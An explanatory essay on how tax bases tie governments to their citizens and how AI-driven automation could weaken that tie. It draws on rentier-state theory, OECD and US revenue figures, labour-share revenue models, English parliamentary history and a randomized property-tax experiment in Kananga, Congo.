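# Designing tax bases that keep governments dependent on citizens in an automated economy

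## How taxes can tie a government to its people, and what automation changes

A tax base is what a government taxes, such as wages, spending, land, company profits or, in some recent proposals, computing. Finance ministries mostly choose tax bases for practical reasons, such as how much money each one raises and how hard the tax is to dodge. Since the early twentieth century, some social scientists have argued that the choice also has political consequences. They hold that a government has more reason to keep its people prosperous and listen to them when it depends on their taxes than when its money comes from elsewhere.

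Artificial intelligence (AI) gives us a new reason to consider this old argument. Rich countries raise roughly half of their tax revenue from people's incomes and social security contributions that workers and employers pay on wages. If machines come to do most of the work, governments will need another source of money. No country has reached that point, but many governments already rely largely on oil, land, grants or the profits of a few companies. Their record is the nearest thing we have to evidence about what such a change would do.

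### Fiscal sociology and the rentier state

During the First World War, the Austrian sociologist Rudolf Goldscheid proposed a "fiscal sociology". He argued that anyone who wants to understand a state should start with its budget, because accounts are harder to embellish than official ideals. The economist Joseph Schumpeter took up this idea in his 1918 essay *The Crisis of the Tax State*. In Schumpeter's account, the princes of Austria and the German lands lived on their own estates and feudal dues until these could no longer cover the cost of war. They then had to ask assemblies of nobles, clergy and towns for money, and the modern state grew up around collecting and spending it. Schumpeter also saw that taxation has a limit, because a state that lives on private incomes cannot take so much that people stop earning them.

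Charles Tilly argued in 1990 that states became more inclusive and responsive largely because they relied on their populations for money and soldiers. Margaret Levi stressed in 1988 that even tax collection depends on most people complying without being forced. Inspectors cannot check everybody, so a government has to keep enough goodwill for the rest to pay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might lose influence to AI step by step, builds on both arguments.

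The idea of the rentier state, one funded mainly by income it does not have to raise from its people, is the same argument in reverse. In economics, rent is income from holding something scarce, beyond what it takes to bring that thing into use. The economist Hossein Mahdavy used the term "rentier state" in 1970 for countries such as Iran whose governments regularly received large rents from abroad, in Iran's case from oil. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in 1987 for the Arab oil states, where a small number of people produce the rent, the government receives it, and most of the population encounters it only through government spending. Statistical studies have linked oil income to weaker democracy, though not everywhere.

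Behind the slogan that taxation brings representation there are two separate mechanisms, and they can come apart.

One way taxes tie a government to its people is by giving it a financial interest in their welfare and cooperation. If its money comes from what people earn and spend, it loses revenue when they fall ill, leave the country, stop working or cheat on their taxes. It therefore has a reason to pay for schools, courts and roads, and to avoid provoking people. It has this reason even if taxpayers never notice how much they pay. The strength of the incentive depends on the government's revenue dependence, which is how much its income falls if its citizens become poorer, leave or refuse to cooperate.

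Taxes can also tie a government to its people by changing how citizens behave. People who hand over money may feel that it is still partly theirs, ask where it went, and punish officials who waste it. To do so, they have to notice that they are paying. A sales tax hidden in shop prices can make government revenue depend on shoppers' prosperity while giving them little reason to complain. A small annual fee that residents must pay in person can lead many of them to complain, even though it raises very little money.

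A ruler's need for taxes also gives people little influence unless they can withhold the money and bargain over the terms, as the English did through Parliament. French kings needed their peasants' taxes for centuries but rarely consulted them.

Taxes are only one of the ties between a government and its people. Voters can remove a government regardless of who funds it, and rulers also need soldiers who will obey and officials who will do the work.

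### What governments live on now

Taxes in the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, averaged 34.1% of GDP in 2024, the highest figure on record, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). The latest complete breakdown is for 2023 and covers national and local government together.

| Share of all tax revenue, 2023 (%) | OECD average | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 23.7 | 40.0 |
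| Social security contributions | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| Corporate income tax | 11.9 | 8.6 |
| Property taxes | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Value-added tax | 20.5 | 0.0 |
| Other taxes on goods and services | 10.8 | 16.6 |
| Everything else | 2.6 | 0.1 |

The first two rows add up to 49% of tax revenue for the average OECD country and 63.5% for the United States. Some of that is not a tax on wages, because personal income tax also falls on investments, self-employment, pensions and benefits, according to an OECD (2025) study of 29 member countries. But tax revenue also depends on wages in a way the table doesn't show. Businesses collect value-added tax (VAT) at each stage of production and the final buyer bears it, so it comes out of household spending, and most households spend what they earn. This matters most in low- and middle-income countries, which get more than half of their tax revenue from goods and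 services, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue context*. Lost wages there would reduce tax revenue by reducing household spending.

The US federal government depends more on workers than the combined figures suggest, because property and sales taxes go mainly to states and localities. It collected $5,235 billion in fiscal 2025 (Congressional Budget Office, 2025). In the first seven months of fiscal 2026, individual income taxes and payroll taxes (the American name for social security contributions) supplied 85% of its revenue, or $2,831 billion of $3,320 billion (Congressional Budget Office, *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026*, 2026). Corporate income tax supplied 6%, barely more than customs duties. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, subtract the income tax on business and investment income and estimate that about three quarters of federal tax revenue comes from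 labour, counting retirement income as labour income.

So far governments are relying more on taxing wages, and less on the tax bases that are supposed to replace them. Personal income tax and social contributions together rose from an average of 11.3% of GDP in OECD countries in 1965 to 17.0% in 2023, though the average now covers more countries. The OECD (2025) attributes 2024's record tax revenue to labour taxes. In 2025, tax on a single worker with average pay reached 35.1% of the cost of employing that worker, the highest level in almost a decade, according to the Financial Times' *Taxes on wages hit decade high across OECD countries*. In the United States, which has the leading AI companies, corporate tax receipts fell by $86 billion, or 24%, in the first nine months of fiscal 2026, while income and payroll taxes rose, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal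 Year 2026* (2026). Anyone who expects profits to replace wages as the main source of revenue has to account for that fall.

### What a falling labour share does to the money

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood work out the most that a tax on this share could raise. They call capital's share of income *a*, so the labour share is 1 − *a*. They use *e* for the responsiveness of work to tax, meaning that people work *e*% less if they keep 1% less of each dollar they earn.

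A flat tax at rate *t* on labour income raises *t*(1 − *a*) as a share of output. Raising the rate also makes people work less, which shrinks output. The shrinkage is mild when labour is a small part of production. Labour income shrinks in the same proportion as output, and by less than the hours worked, because workers who become scarcer command higher wages. Put together, total revenue moves in proportion to

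*t* × (1 − *t*)^(*e*(1 − *a*)).

The first factor rises with the tax rate and the second one falls. Their product peaks at a rate of 1/(1 + *e*(1 − *a*)). Multiplying that rate by the labour share gives the most that a labour tax can raise as a share of output:

(1 − *a*) / (1 + *e*(1 − *a*)).

The results for *e* = 0.5 are below. The last column shows how much revenue the tax would raise if the rate stayed at 35%, which is close to today's burden on an average single worker.

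| Capital's share | Labour share | Rate that raises the most | Most revenue, % of output | Revenue at a fixed 35% rate, % of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 77% | 46% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 87% | 26% | 10.5% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 3.5% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 99.5% | 1% | 0.35% |

The last column is a better guide than the ceiling because it keeps tax rates where voters have accepted them, so revenue falls in step with the labour share. With *e* = 0.5, the labour share would have to fall below about 19% before the ceiling dropped under the 17% of GDP that OECD countries now raise from personal income taxes and social contributions. But by then the government would be taking more than 90% of every wage, and it would have met resistance long before that.

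Korinek and Lockwood simplify the formula by holding the capital stock and the consumption tax constant, using one flat rate, and assuming a standard production function in which labour's share does not depend on how many hours people work. The formula also gives revenue as a share of output rather than in dollars. If automation made the economy ten times larger while the labour share fell from 60% to 10%, total wages would still rise by two thirds. Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that labour earnings could rise or fall in absolute terms.

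*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, November 2026) estimates the effects of a smaller and nearer change. It models the European Union, where most countries tax labour more heavily than capital and fund health care and education through taxes. In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5% of tasks in the private sector and 2.5% in public services, and each newly automated task at first costs 20% less. Output grows by 12%, and wages and tax receipts rise, but the budget deficit still widens by nearly one percentage point of the economy's value added. Almost all of this increase comes from income moving from wages to more lightly taxed capital, so the deficit grows most in countries with a wide gap between the two tax rates. It grows over three times as much in Greece or Slovakia as in the Netherlands or Luxembourg.

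That result assumes that public services expand as people's demand for them does. If governments instead hold services fixed in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. But if foreigners own the new machines, part of the income leaves the country and escapes its consumption tax, and the budget worsens even with services fixed. The model has no unemployment, and its main scenario lets capital flow in freely from abroad. If the capital stock is fixed instead, wages fall.

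Economists' usual answer to the shrinking base is to tax consumption. Korinek and Lockwood show that a steady consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, so it still raises revenue when wages are gone. They roughly estimate that a 37.5% tax on all consumption could replace every existing American tax. In the extreme case of an economy with no labour, they find that raising the consumption tax makes people more equal, until differences in wealth hardly matter and an equal government payment to everyone determines what people can buy.

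This is hard to fault as a way to raise and distribute money with little waste, but it puts citizens in a strange position, because everyone in that economy depends on the government for the money to pay the tax. Korinek and Lockwood set out to find the tax that distorts the economy least, which is a separate question from whether the tax gives people any hold over the government.

### Would AI turn governments into rentiers?

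Kulveit and colleagues think automation would weaken the hold that taxes give citizens over their government. Today, they argue, a government that wants revenue has to look after the people who produce it, which means educating them and leaving them free enough to innovate. If AI systems produce most of the output, the revenue will come from AI profits, and the government will depend on AI systems instead of citizens. It would then lose less by rolling back people's rights. They expect AI to loosen the government's other ties to its people at the same time, by replacing the soldiers and officials who might have refused an order. This is a large part of their case, because a government that still needed its people for its army would have to keep them on its side even if it needed no tax from them.

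Kulveit and colleagues also argue that the remedy most people suggest first, taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income, would move the problem from the economy to the state. Households would be safe from poverty for as long as the state chose to keep paying. But in their view, the people who used to finance the government would now depend on it for income, which would give it economic leverage over them.

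Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine reach a similar conclusion in their 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*. The title plays on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse by their people than their wealth would allow. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring a return on investment and can threaten the organisations' hold on power. Labour-replacing AI removes the return. They expect its effect to be worse than oil's, because oil runs out, which gives its owners a reason to develop other industries, and because extracting it still takes workers. They also argue that a government that gets nothing back from an educated workforce has no financial reason to fund schools, even if parents will always want human teachers.

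They also name a warning sign that anyone can check. If rich countries start to depend on AI companies for revenue the way resource states depend on oil, the resource curse is setting in. By their figures, resources supply about 30% of state revenue in Norway, a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75% in Saudi Arabia. In the average OECD country, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in 2022 and 11.9% in 2023, so this measure has barely changed so far.

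The weak point of the argument is the comparison with oil states, because they differ so much from one another. The Intelligence Curse itself discusses Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared. Between 1995 and 2014 the two countries had about the same resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend on welfare when they fear revolt, as Oman's did. Drago and Laine accept this, but doubt that it would apply to a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, which could spot a revolt early and put it down.

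Norway is the happier exception. It had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Rich democracies would go into automation with institutions more like Norway's than Equatorial Guinea's, which is some reason for optimism. But Norway never stopped taxing its workers. In OECD figures, personal income tax and social contributions still make up 45% of its tax revenue, not far below the average. Norway's experience shows that a democracy can manage a large windfall on top of ordinary taxes, but not whether it could manage one without them.

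The other doubts concern the premise. Korinek and Lockwood allow that people may still want goods and services from other people even when machines are extremely capable, in which case the labour share would stop falling before it reached zero. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American labour share as remarkably stable at around 60% for more than a century, whereas Korinek and Lockwood write that it has already declined in recent decades. American tax receipts do not show wages collapsing yet. According to the Congressional Budget Office, federal payroll taxes brought in 5% more from October 2025 to April 2026 than in the same period a year earlier, and taxes withheld from pay and other income brought in 3% more.

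Total wages may also rise while their share falls, as they do in the main European scenario of Bastani and colleagues. That would help workers' living standards much more than their influence. If taxes on work shrink from half of a government's revenue to a tenth, a general refusal to pay them would cost the government only a tenth of its revenue, even if workers are well paid.

In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine write that incentives shape societies over the long run, but that cultures and institutions are very slow to change, so they don't treat the outcome as settled. Their caution seems right. A change of tax base alters how much a government stands to lose by neglecting its people, but elections, courts, armies and habits also affect whether it does.

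### Four questions to put to a tax base

A tax can make a government depend on the people whose activity or property creates the revenue. Payroll tax revenue comes from the work of most adults in the country, so a government that wants more of it has to care whether they are healthy and employed. Oil royalties come from an oilfield and the few firms that work it. A tax on AI profits could turn out to be closer to the royalty, even though the law describes it as an ordinary company tax.

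A tax gives the broad population power over a government only if the population itself can withhold the money. Workers can do this by striking, cutting their hours, emigrating or working for undeclared cash. Landowners can hold back a payment, but they cannot take the land with them. Where a few companies supply most of the revenue, those companies hold the power to withhold it, and the government will listen to them first.

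Even taxes on work are easy for the people paying them to overlook. According to the Congressional Budget Office, $2,228 billion of the $2,831 billion that American income and payroll taxes raised during those seven months was withheld tax. Employers sent most of that to the government before workers received it. Taxes included in shop prices are even harder to notice.

A household's net contribution is the tax it pays minus the transfers it receives, which are payments for which the government gets no work or goods in return. Take a household that lives entirely on a $30,000 transfer and spends all of it in shops that charge 20% VAT. It pays $5,000 in tax, sees the tax on every receipt, and could withhold some of it by spending less, but its net contribution is still minus $25,000. If the government cuts the transfer by $1,000, it loses about $167 in VAT and is $833 better off. When a worker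 taxed at 35% loses $1,000 in wages, the same government is $350 worse off, before counting the VAT on what the worker no longer buys.

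## England's Parliament and the bargain over taxes

England is the usual example of taxpayers gaining power over a government by withholding money. Between 1215 and 1689, its kings repeatedly ran short of money in wartime and asked for more from their richer subjects, who asked for something in return. Scholars disagree about how much of Parliament's power came from these exchanges. The answer affects how much power we should expect citizens to gain from a government's need for taxes today.

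### From Magna Carta to the Glorious Revolution

In 1215 King John had just lost a war in France, after nearly two decades of heavy demands on his barons. They rebelled and made him accept Magna Carta, in which he promised not to levy special taxes on his tenants without the common counsel of the kingdom.

Later kings called assemblies of barons, and eventually also of men from the counties and towns, often to ask for money. The barons refused all ten grants that Henry III requested in the two decades after 1237, as Boucoyannis recounts in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (2015). When an assembly agreed to pay, it usually asked the king to confirm Magna Carta again. By 1400 Parliament had made that request forty times, partly because kings kept breaking the charter's promises.

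*Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how the Stuart kings, who came to the throne in 1603, tried hard to escape this arrangement. People expected a king to "live on his own", funding the government from his estates and customary dues and asking Parliament for taxes only in emergencies such as war. Royal lands brought in about half of the yearly revenue when James I became king. But Elizabeth I had already sold a quarter of them, James sold another quarter, and his son Charles I sold the rest. Every sale reduced the next year's income. In 1617 James took in £450,000, only £80,000 of it from land, and spent £486,000.

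Parliament would have given the kings more money, but on conditions they did not want to accept, so they looked for money they could raise without its consent. James used threats to borrow £111,891 in 1604–5, promised to repay it in a year, and still owed £20,363 at the end of 1609. Charles demanded a loan in 1626 and jailed leading refusers or forced them into military service abroad. Both kings sold monopolies over existing trades, such as soap and starch. In 1640 Charles's government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had stored in the Tower of London for safety, and many of them went bankrupt.

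New customs duties threatened Parliament most. In the 1630s they almost balanced Charles I's budget, and a balanced budget would have let him rule without calling Parliament. Parliament had contributed to this by refusing him taxes, which gave him more reason to look for money elsewhere. Withholding taxes gives people power over a ruler only while the ruler cannot raise the money another way.

North and Weingast cite research by John Veitch, who found that medieval kings mostly honoured their debts but sometimes robbed their lenders once they found a more plentiful source of money. Philip IV of France did this to the Templars, a wealthy order of knights.

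The quarrel in England led to civil war in 1642 and the execution of Charles. The Stuarts returned in 1660 and were removed again in the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The king's need for money had brought him into conflict with Parliament, but North and Weingast doubt that his opponents would have won if he had had a standing army, as the French and Spanish kings did.

In the settlement that followed, Parliament secured the sole right to approve new taxes and limited the Crown's other sources of revenue. It soon gained the right to audit government spending. Kings could no longer dismiss judges who ruled against them. In return, Parliament voted enough tax to keep the government solvent, and the new king, William III, used the money to fight France.

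Government borrowing rose more than tenfold between 1688 and 1697. North and Weingast conclude that lenders now trusted the government to repay because it could no longer change the terms of a loan without the consent of Parliament, which represented wealthy people. The war gave William more reason to borrow, but the Stuarts had also wanted loans and had mostly used threats to get them.

### Why rulers listen to some taxpayers and not others

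Parliament represented a small part of the population, although many other people paid taxes. Bates and Lien (1985) offer an explanation in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*. In their model, a government that wants revenue may let taxpayers influence its policies so that they pay more willingly. The more easily taxpayers can move their wealth, the better the bargain they get.

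A simple way to write down the idea is to say that the revenue from each taxpayer equals

*t* × *B*(*t*, *p*),

where *t* is the tax rate, *p* is the government's policy, and *B* is the tax base, here the wealth that the taxpayer leaves where the ruler can tax it. *B* shrinks when the rate rises, because people hide their wealth or send it away. It shrinks less if they like the policy. A ruler can therefore raise more money by adopting policies that taxpayers want, but only if their tax base responds. If the wealth cannot move, *B* stays the same whatever the ruler does, and pleasing its owner brings in nothing.

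Suppose a king taxes a merchant who has £1,000 of goods and a landowner who receives £3,000 in rents. The merchant wants the king to tolerate a religious minority, and the landowner wants him to suppress it. For each percentage point of tax, the merchant sends 2% of the goods abroad if the king tolerates the minority and 5% if he suppresses it. The landowner cannot move the land, so the king takes 30% of the rents in either case.

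| | King tolerates the minority | King suppresses the minority |
|---|---|---|
| Rate that raises the most from the merchant | 25% | 10% |
| Goods the merchant leaves in the country | £500 | £500 |
| Tax from the merchant | £125 | £50 |
| Tax from the landowner | £900 | £900 |
| Total | £1,025 | £950 |

The king chooses tolerance and is £75 better off, although the landowner pays almost nine tenths of the tax and wanted the opposite. If the king then needs another £300 for a war, he has to raise the landowner's rate to 40%, because taxing the merchant at more than 25% would bring in less from him. Bates and Lien say that their analysis helps to explain the limitations of democracy as well as its origins. The example suggests why, since the king follows the merchant's wishes on policy but takes the extra money from the landowner.

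England's medieval Jews also paid heavily and had no way to withhold the money. In the 1240s their wealth equalled about a third of the coin in circulation. By 1258, according to Boucoyannis, the Crown had taken more than half of their capital in taxes, and by 1290 they were too poor to be a useful source of revenue. That year Edward I asked Parliament for £110,000, the largest tax of his reign. Parliament demanded that he expel the Jews, and he did so within months. Boucoyannis attributes the expulsion to antisemitism and social causes, and argues that Edward gave up very little by agreeing.

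Some broader evidence suggests that mobile wealth favours taxation by consent. Karaman and Pamuk (2013), in *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe*, compared how well early modern states raised revenue and found no significant overall difference between representative and authoritarian governments. Under pressure from war, however, representative governments did better in commercial economies and authoritarian ones in agrarian economies. This fits the model, since tax collectors can find land more easily than a merchant's cash.

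But moving wealth abroad is only one way to withhold it. English lords could not move their land either, but they had armed followers and could refuse to pay as a group. The landowner in the example loses because he acts alone and peacefully. Ordinary taxpayers today are often in the same position. A rich company can put pressure on a government by relocating, but taxpayers who cannot leave need unions, elections or mass refusal to pay.

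In *Democratic spillovers*, Silve extends this reasoning to countries where only the elite can move its wealth abroad. In that model, liberal democracies elsewhere strengthen the elite at home.

### Did strong kings create Parliament?

Boucoyannis thinks the usual story gets the order of events wrong. Parliament had taken its basic form by 1295, three centuries before the Stuarts, so their quarrels with it cannot explain its origin. Magna Carta, the earlier bargain, also looks less like a bargain when examined closely. King John was weak in 1215, but the barons rebelled because he had been strong enough to raise more than six times as much as his predecessor, after inflation. None of the charter's 63 clauses provided for a parliament, and only two were about taxation, both of which kings left out when they reissued it.

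In this account, representation began as a duty. Great lords had to attend parliament because they held their land from the king, and they faced penalties if they stayed away without permission. The king ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full power to bind their communities, so that nobody at home could later refuse to pay what the representatives had agreed. The communities also had to pay their representatives' costs, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Until the 1320s parliaments often met without these representatives, who attended six of the fifty held between 1258 and 1286.

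Boucoyannis supports the argument by comparing England with the rest of Europe. Towns in León were sending representatives in the late 1180s, long before English towns did, and 130 towns sent representatives to the assembly of Castile and León in 1295. But kings in most of continental Europe were too weak to tax their nobles, who therefore had little reason to defend the assemblies where rulers set taxes. The towns could not resist the king on their own, and the assemblies declined. English kings taxed their nobles heavily enough to give them a reason to organise. In the 1290s England could raise as many men and as much money as France, with less than a fifth of France's population.

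Boucoyannis develops the argument in a 2021 book, *Kings as Judges*, which emphasizes the courts more. People of every rank relied on royal justice, which gave them a common reason to deal with the central government. One chapter, *No Taxation of Elites, No Representative Institutions*, uses the taxes nobles paid to argue that the English state was stronger than the French one.

This is a serious objection to the idea that a government's need for money creates representation by itself. It is a much weaker objection to North and Weingast, who wrote about how an existing parliament gained control over the king. Boucoyannis accepts that bargaining can matter at that stage. Rich democracies already have parliaments, so this later stage is more relevant to what automation might do to them. The argument about nobles is also relevant, because it suggests that a legislature gains powerful defenders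 when the people most able to resist the government also fund it.

### Early assemblies outside England

The political scientist David Stasavage puts more weight on rulers' weakness. In his 2020 book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, he argues that councils and assemblies were common in many parts of the world, especially where rulers had few officials. Such rulers could not easily find out what people produced, so they had to ask for cooperation. Chinese emperors had a large bureaucracy early on, so they could tax without asking. Rich Europeans could also take their money to a neighbouring state, which was much harder in a unified empire.

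Stasavage and Boucoyannis may both be right, because they are partly explaining different things. A weak ruler may have to consult a council of elders or bargain with one town after another. Boucoyannis agrees that such local bargaining was common, but argues that only a strong state could turn it into a parliament whose decisions bound a whole country.

In *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time*, Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues (2026) compared 31 premodern societies, some at more than one date, for a total of 40 cases. They scored each case for autocracy using signs such as hereditary succession, the size of the ruler's palace and whether ordinary people had open spaces where they could assemble. How rulers financed their power was most strongly related to the score, while population was at most weakly related to it.

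According to the Field Museum (2026), where Feinman works, societies tended to be more autocratic if their leaders controlled the main source of revenue, such as a mine, a trade route, slave labour or plunder. Societies that relied on broad taxes or community labour tended to share power more widely. But autocracy may have come first, because an autocrat can seize a mine more easily than a council can and then use its income to stay in power.

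Researchers in this field call money from a broad population "internal" revenue and money from sources the ruler controls "external" revenue. *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States* (Blanton and Fargher, 2009) classifies revenue by who controls its source, so revenue from a mine is external if the ruler owns the mine and internal if the ruler taxes the people who run it. The same distinction could apply to a data centre. The book also counts taxes on foreign trade as external. By that standard, at least 60% of James I's revenue in 1617 was external, because it came from his lands and from customs. He had to deal with Parliament's reluctant taxpayers only when this revenue was not enough.

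### Paying taxes and getting the vote

American colonists made the slogan "No taxation without representation" famous in the 1760s and 1770s. They argued that only their own representatives could tax them, and they had none in the British Parliament. Britain repealed several taxes after protests but kept one on tea, which raised little money and helped to pay colonial officials. In 1773 protesters in Boston threw the taxed tea from three ships into the harbour.

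Boucoyannis points out that British taxation of the American colonies led to a revolution rather than a bargain, and that the colonies already had representative assemblies. The colonists objected to Parliament's claim that it could tax them at all, and even a small tax on tea made that claim obvious.

In Britain, paying taxes did not get most people a vote for centuries. Eighteenth-century governments relied heavily on taxes on everyday goods such as beer, salt and soap, which voters and non-voters alike had to buy. Parliament extended the vote in stages during the nineteenth century, under pressure from mass protest and from parties competing for supporters. In 1918, after a war in which millions of men had served, Parliament gave the vote to almost all men and stopped disqualifying people on poor relief. Women got the vote on equal terms with men in 1928, after decades of campaigning.

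Most British workers first paid income tax during the Second World War, after they had been voting for a generation. Mass suffrage therefore did not depend on ordinary people paying direct taxes, and it need not end if they stop. But the state's need for soldiers did help bring about mass suffrage, and machines could reduce that need too.

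## Cities in Congo and Sierra Leone that began to tax their residents

In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods of the city of Kananga. Weigel, in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), measured whether people in those neighbourhoods then asked for more of a say in government than people in the other neighbourhoods. English history allows no such comparison, because nobody can observe whether taxpayers would have demanded less of the Crown if it had taxed them less.

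### The first property tax in Kananga

Kananga has about a million inhabitants, and the average household in the study earned roughly $106 a month. In 2015 the provincial government collected only $0.23 in tax per inhabitant. Most of its money came from a few firms, such as mining and mobile phone companies, as Weigel explained in *No participation without taxation?*, an earlier post about the experiment. In the city, 39% of residents had heard of the provincial tax ministry.

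That year the national government unexpectedly split the country's 11 provinces into 26, and the provincial government in Kananga lost a territory rich in diamonds. Its finance minister put the fall in revenue at 40%. The governor turned to a property tax that was already law but that the government had never tried to collect from ordinary households. The Stuart kings had called Parliament for much the same reason, when their other revenue ran short.

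The experiment divided the city into 431 neighbourhoods and assigned 253 of them to the campaign, which ran from April to December 2016. Collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked the owner to pay on the spot. About 90% of owners owed a flat $2 a year, roughly what the median household earned in a day. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to pay at the ministry, and practically nobody did. In both groups, one property in five received a leaflet about the tax, so the comparison separates the effect of the collectors' visits from that of hearing about the tax. Violence in early 2017 kept interviewers out of one district, and four neighbourhoods had no homes, which left 356 for the analysis.

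The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%, and property tax now brought in nearly 5% of the province's revenue. Weigel found no increase in bribes.

The government had cancelled the elections, so Weigel could not use voting to measure political participation. Instead, Weigel worked with the provincial government to give residents two other ways to address it. In early 2017 the finance minister and the head of the tax ministry held five town hall meetings on taxation and public spending. Residents could also put an anonymous evaluation of the provincial government in a locked box in the city centre. Interviewers handed out invitations and evaluation forms the same way in both groups of neighbourhoods.

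| Share of people surveyed who | No collectors | Collectors |
|---|---|---|
| attended a town hall | 17% | 21.5% |
| submitted an evaluation | 9.9% | 12.3% |
| did at least one of these | 16% | 21% |
| did both | 3.5% | 6.2% |

Weigel's main result is that the share of people who attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation rose from 16% to 21%, an increase of 31%. The government cancelled later meetings because of the violence, so a third of the 2,913 people surveyed could only submit an evaluation. This is why the share who did either is lower than the share who attended a meeting when they had the chance.

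Weigel estimated that the average participant gave up slightly more than a day's household income to take part, which is at least as much as most owners owed in tax. Some people lived 13 kilometres from the meetings, and most would have gone by motorcycle taxi, so Weigel based their fares on what the interviewers had paid on the same routes. Weigel valued their time at the wages people reported, counting three hours for a meeting and one for an evaluation. The average cost across everyone, including those who stayed at home, was 43% higher in the taxed neighbourhoods.

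These measurements came eight months after the collectors' visit on average, and the effect did not shrink with time. Weigel also checked whether people had taken part because they resented their untaxed neighbours. Those who lived close to an untaxed neighbourhood took part no more often than those further away, and nobody raised the matter at the meetings.

People in taxed neighbourhoods also said they had less to do with the city chiefs, who organise local services, and were more likely to see roads, water and schools as the provincial government's job. They did not report more interest in national politics. Their attention seems to have shifted to the government that was taxing them.

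### Why being asked mattered more than paying

Weigel considers three explanations. The first, "entitlement", is that people who have paid feel the money is partly theirs and expect something for it. Some laboratory experiments have looked for this effect. The second, "updating", is that the campaign convinces people the government is more capable than they had thought, so trying to influence it seems more worthwhile. The third, "bargaining", is that a demand for tax lets people offer to pay if the government does better.

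Owners who had paid the tax were no more likely to take part than those who had not, which suggests that entitlement was not the main reason for participation. Of the participants from taxed neighbourhoods, 86% had avoided paying. Households that the collectors had registered, however, were about 4 percentage points more likely to take part than households they had missed.

This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the draw decided which neighbourhoods collectors visited but not who registered or paid. Collectors earned money for each house they registered, so they probably missed houses only by mistake, as the city's streets do not follow a grid. Residents, however, chose whether to pay. Among registered households, those who paid were 0.8 percentage points less likely to take part, but the margin of error runs from roughly 8 points less to 6 points more, so an entitlement effect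 as large as the campaign's whole effect remains possible. Weigel replies that payers were already richer and thought better of the government, which should have made them more active even if payment had no effect.

Some evidence supports the updating explanation. People in taxed neighbourhoods thought that the province knew more about taxpayers, collected more money and lost less of it to theft, and the campaign had a larger effect where residents had seen little of the state before. But people who lived across the road from a taxed neighbourhood, and could watch the collectors at work, did not become more active, and people who received several visits were no more active than those who received one. Weigel favoured updating in the earlier post but gives more weight to bargaining in the 2020 paper.

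The evidence for bargaining is mostly what people said at the meetings. About a third of comments explicitly demanded better government in exchange for taxes, while only 12% were questions about how the tax worked. One participant asked why the people of Lukonga should pay "when the roads are in such disastrous condition". Weigel thinks the attendance of people who had already paid counts against a pure bargaining explanation, since they had nothing left to withhold. That seems too strict, because the tax is due every year and they could refuse to pay the next one.

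A later experiment in Kananga suggests that the threat that owners would refuse to pay was real. The government charged randomly chosen owners less than the standard rate. At the full rate 5.6% of owners paid, and at half the rate 12.9% did. Halving the rate therefore raised revenue by about 15%, from 5.6 full payments per 100 owners to the equivalent of 6.45. Residents were limiting what the government could collect, as the merchant does in Bates and Lien's argument.

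If bargaining is the right explanation, taxation makes people more demanding because they are asked for money they can still refuse to pay. They have much less room to refuse taxes withheld from wages or included in shop prices. Everyone the collectors register becomes more demanding, but only a few pay, so the tax raises little revenue. Weigel concludes that a ruler who expects this may choose taxes on trade and consumption instead, even if they do more economic damage.

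Weigel could not test whether residents' new demands led the province to spend its money any better, because the province plans roads and other services over several years and for areas larger than a neighbourhood. The best evidence on that comes from comparing whole towns, as researchers have done in Brazil. The demands also did not come equally from men and women. Three quarters of those who attended the meetings were men, according to a post by Weigel and Elie Kabue Ngindu, a research manager in Kananga, for the ICTD, a research centre on tax in developing countries.

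They add that most residents had never faced this tax before the campaign, and that the effect may wear off as people get used to it. Residents also paid the tax directly to the government, and the government that spent it was in the same city. By contrast, a worker in a rich country may have paid income tax for thirty years through an employer, to a distant capital. The Kananga result is good evidence that a new and visible tax can make people more politically engaged, but it is little help in judging whether they stay engaged once they have paid the tax for years.

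### Tax morale

The government in Kananga rarely punished households that did not pay, so it may seem odd that anyone did. The official penalty was a fine of 1.5 times the tax, on top of the tax itself. An owner who owed $2 would therefore lose $5 if the government enforced the penalty and nothing if it did not. Someone who cared only about the money would pay if

5*p* > 2,

where *p* is the chance of punishment, which means a chance above 40%. Many residents thought the chance was that high. In Weigel's survey, 62% said the government would definitely or very likely punish a neighbour who refused.

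Tax morale is the willingness to pay for reasons other than fear of being caught. If paying is worth *m* dollars to the owner for such reasons, the condition becomes

5*p* + *m* > 2.

With *m* at $1, a 20% chance of punishment is enough. Both parts seem to have mattered in Kananga. Before the campaign, the people who later paid were somewhat more likely than others to expect punishment and had a better opinion of the provincial government. They also tended to have more money, and many households may not have had $2 on hand when the collectors came.

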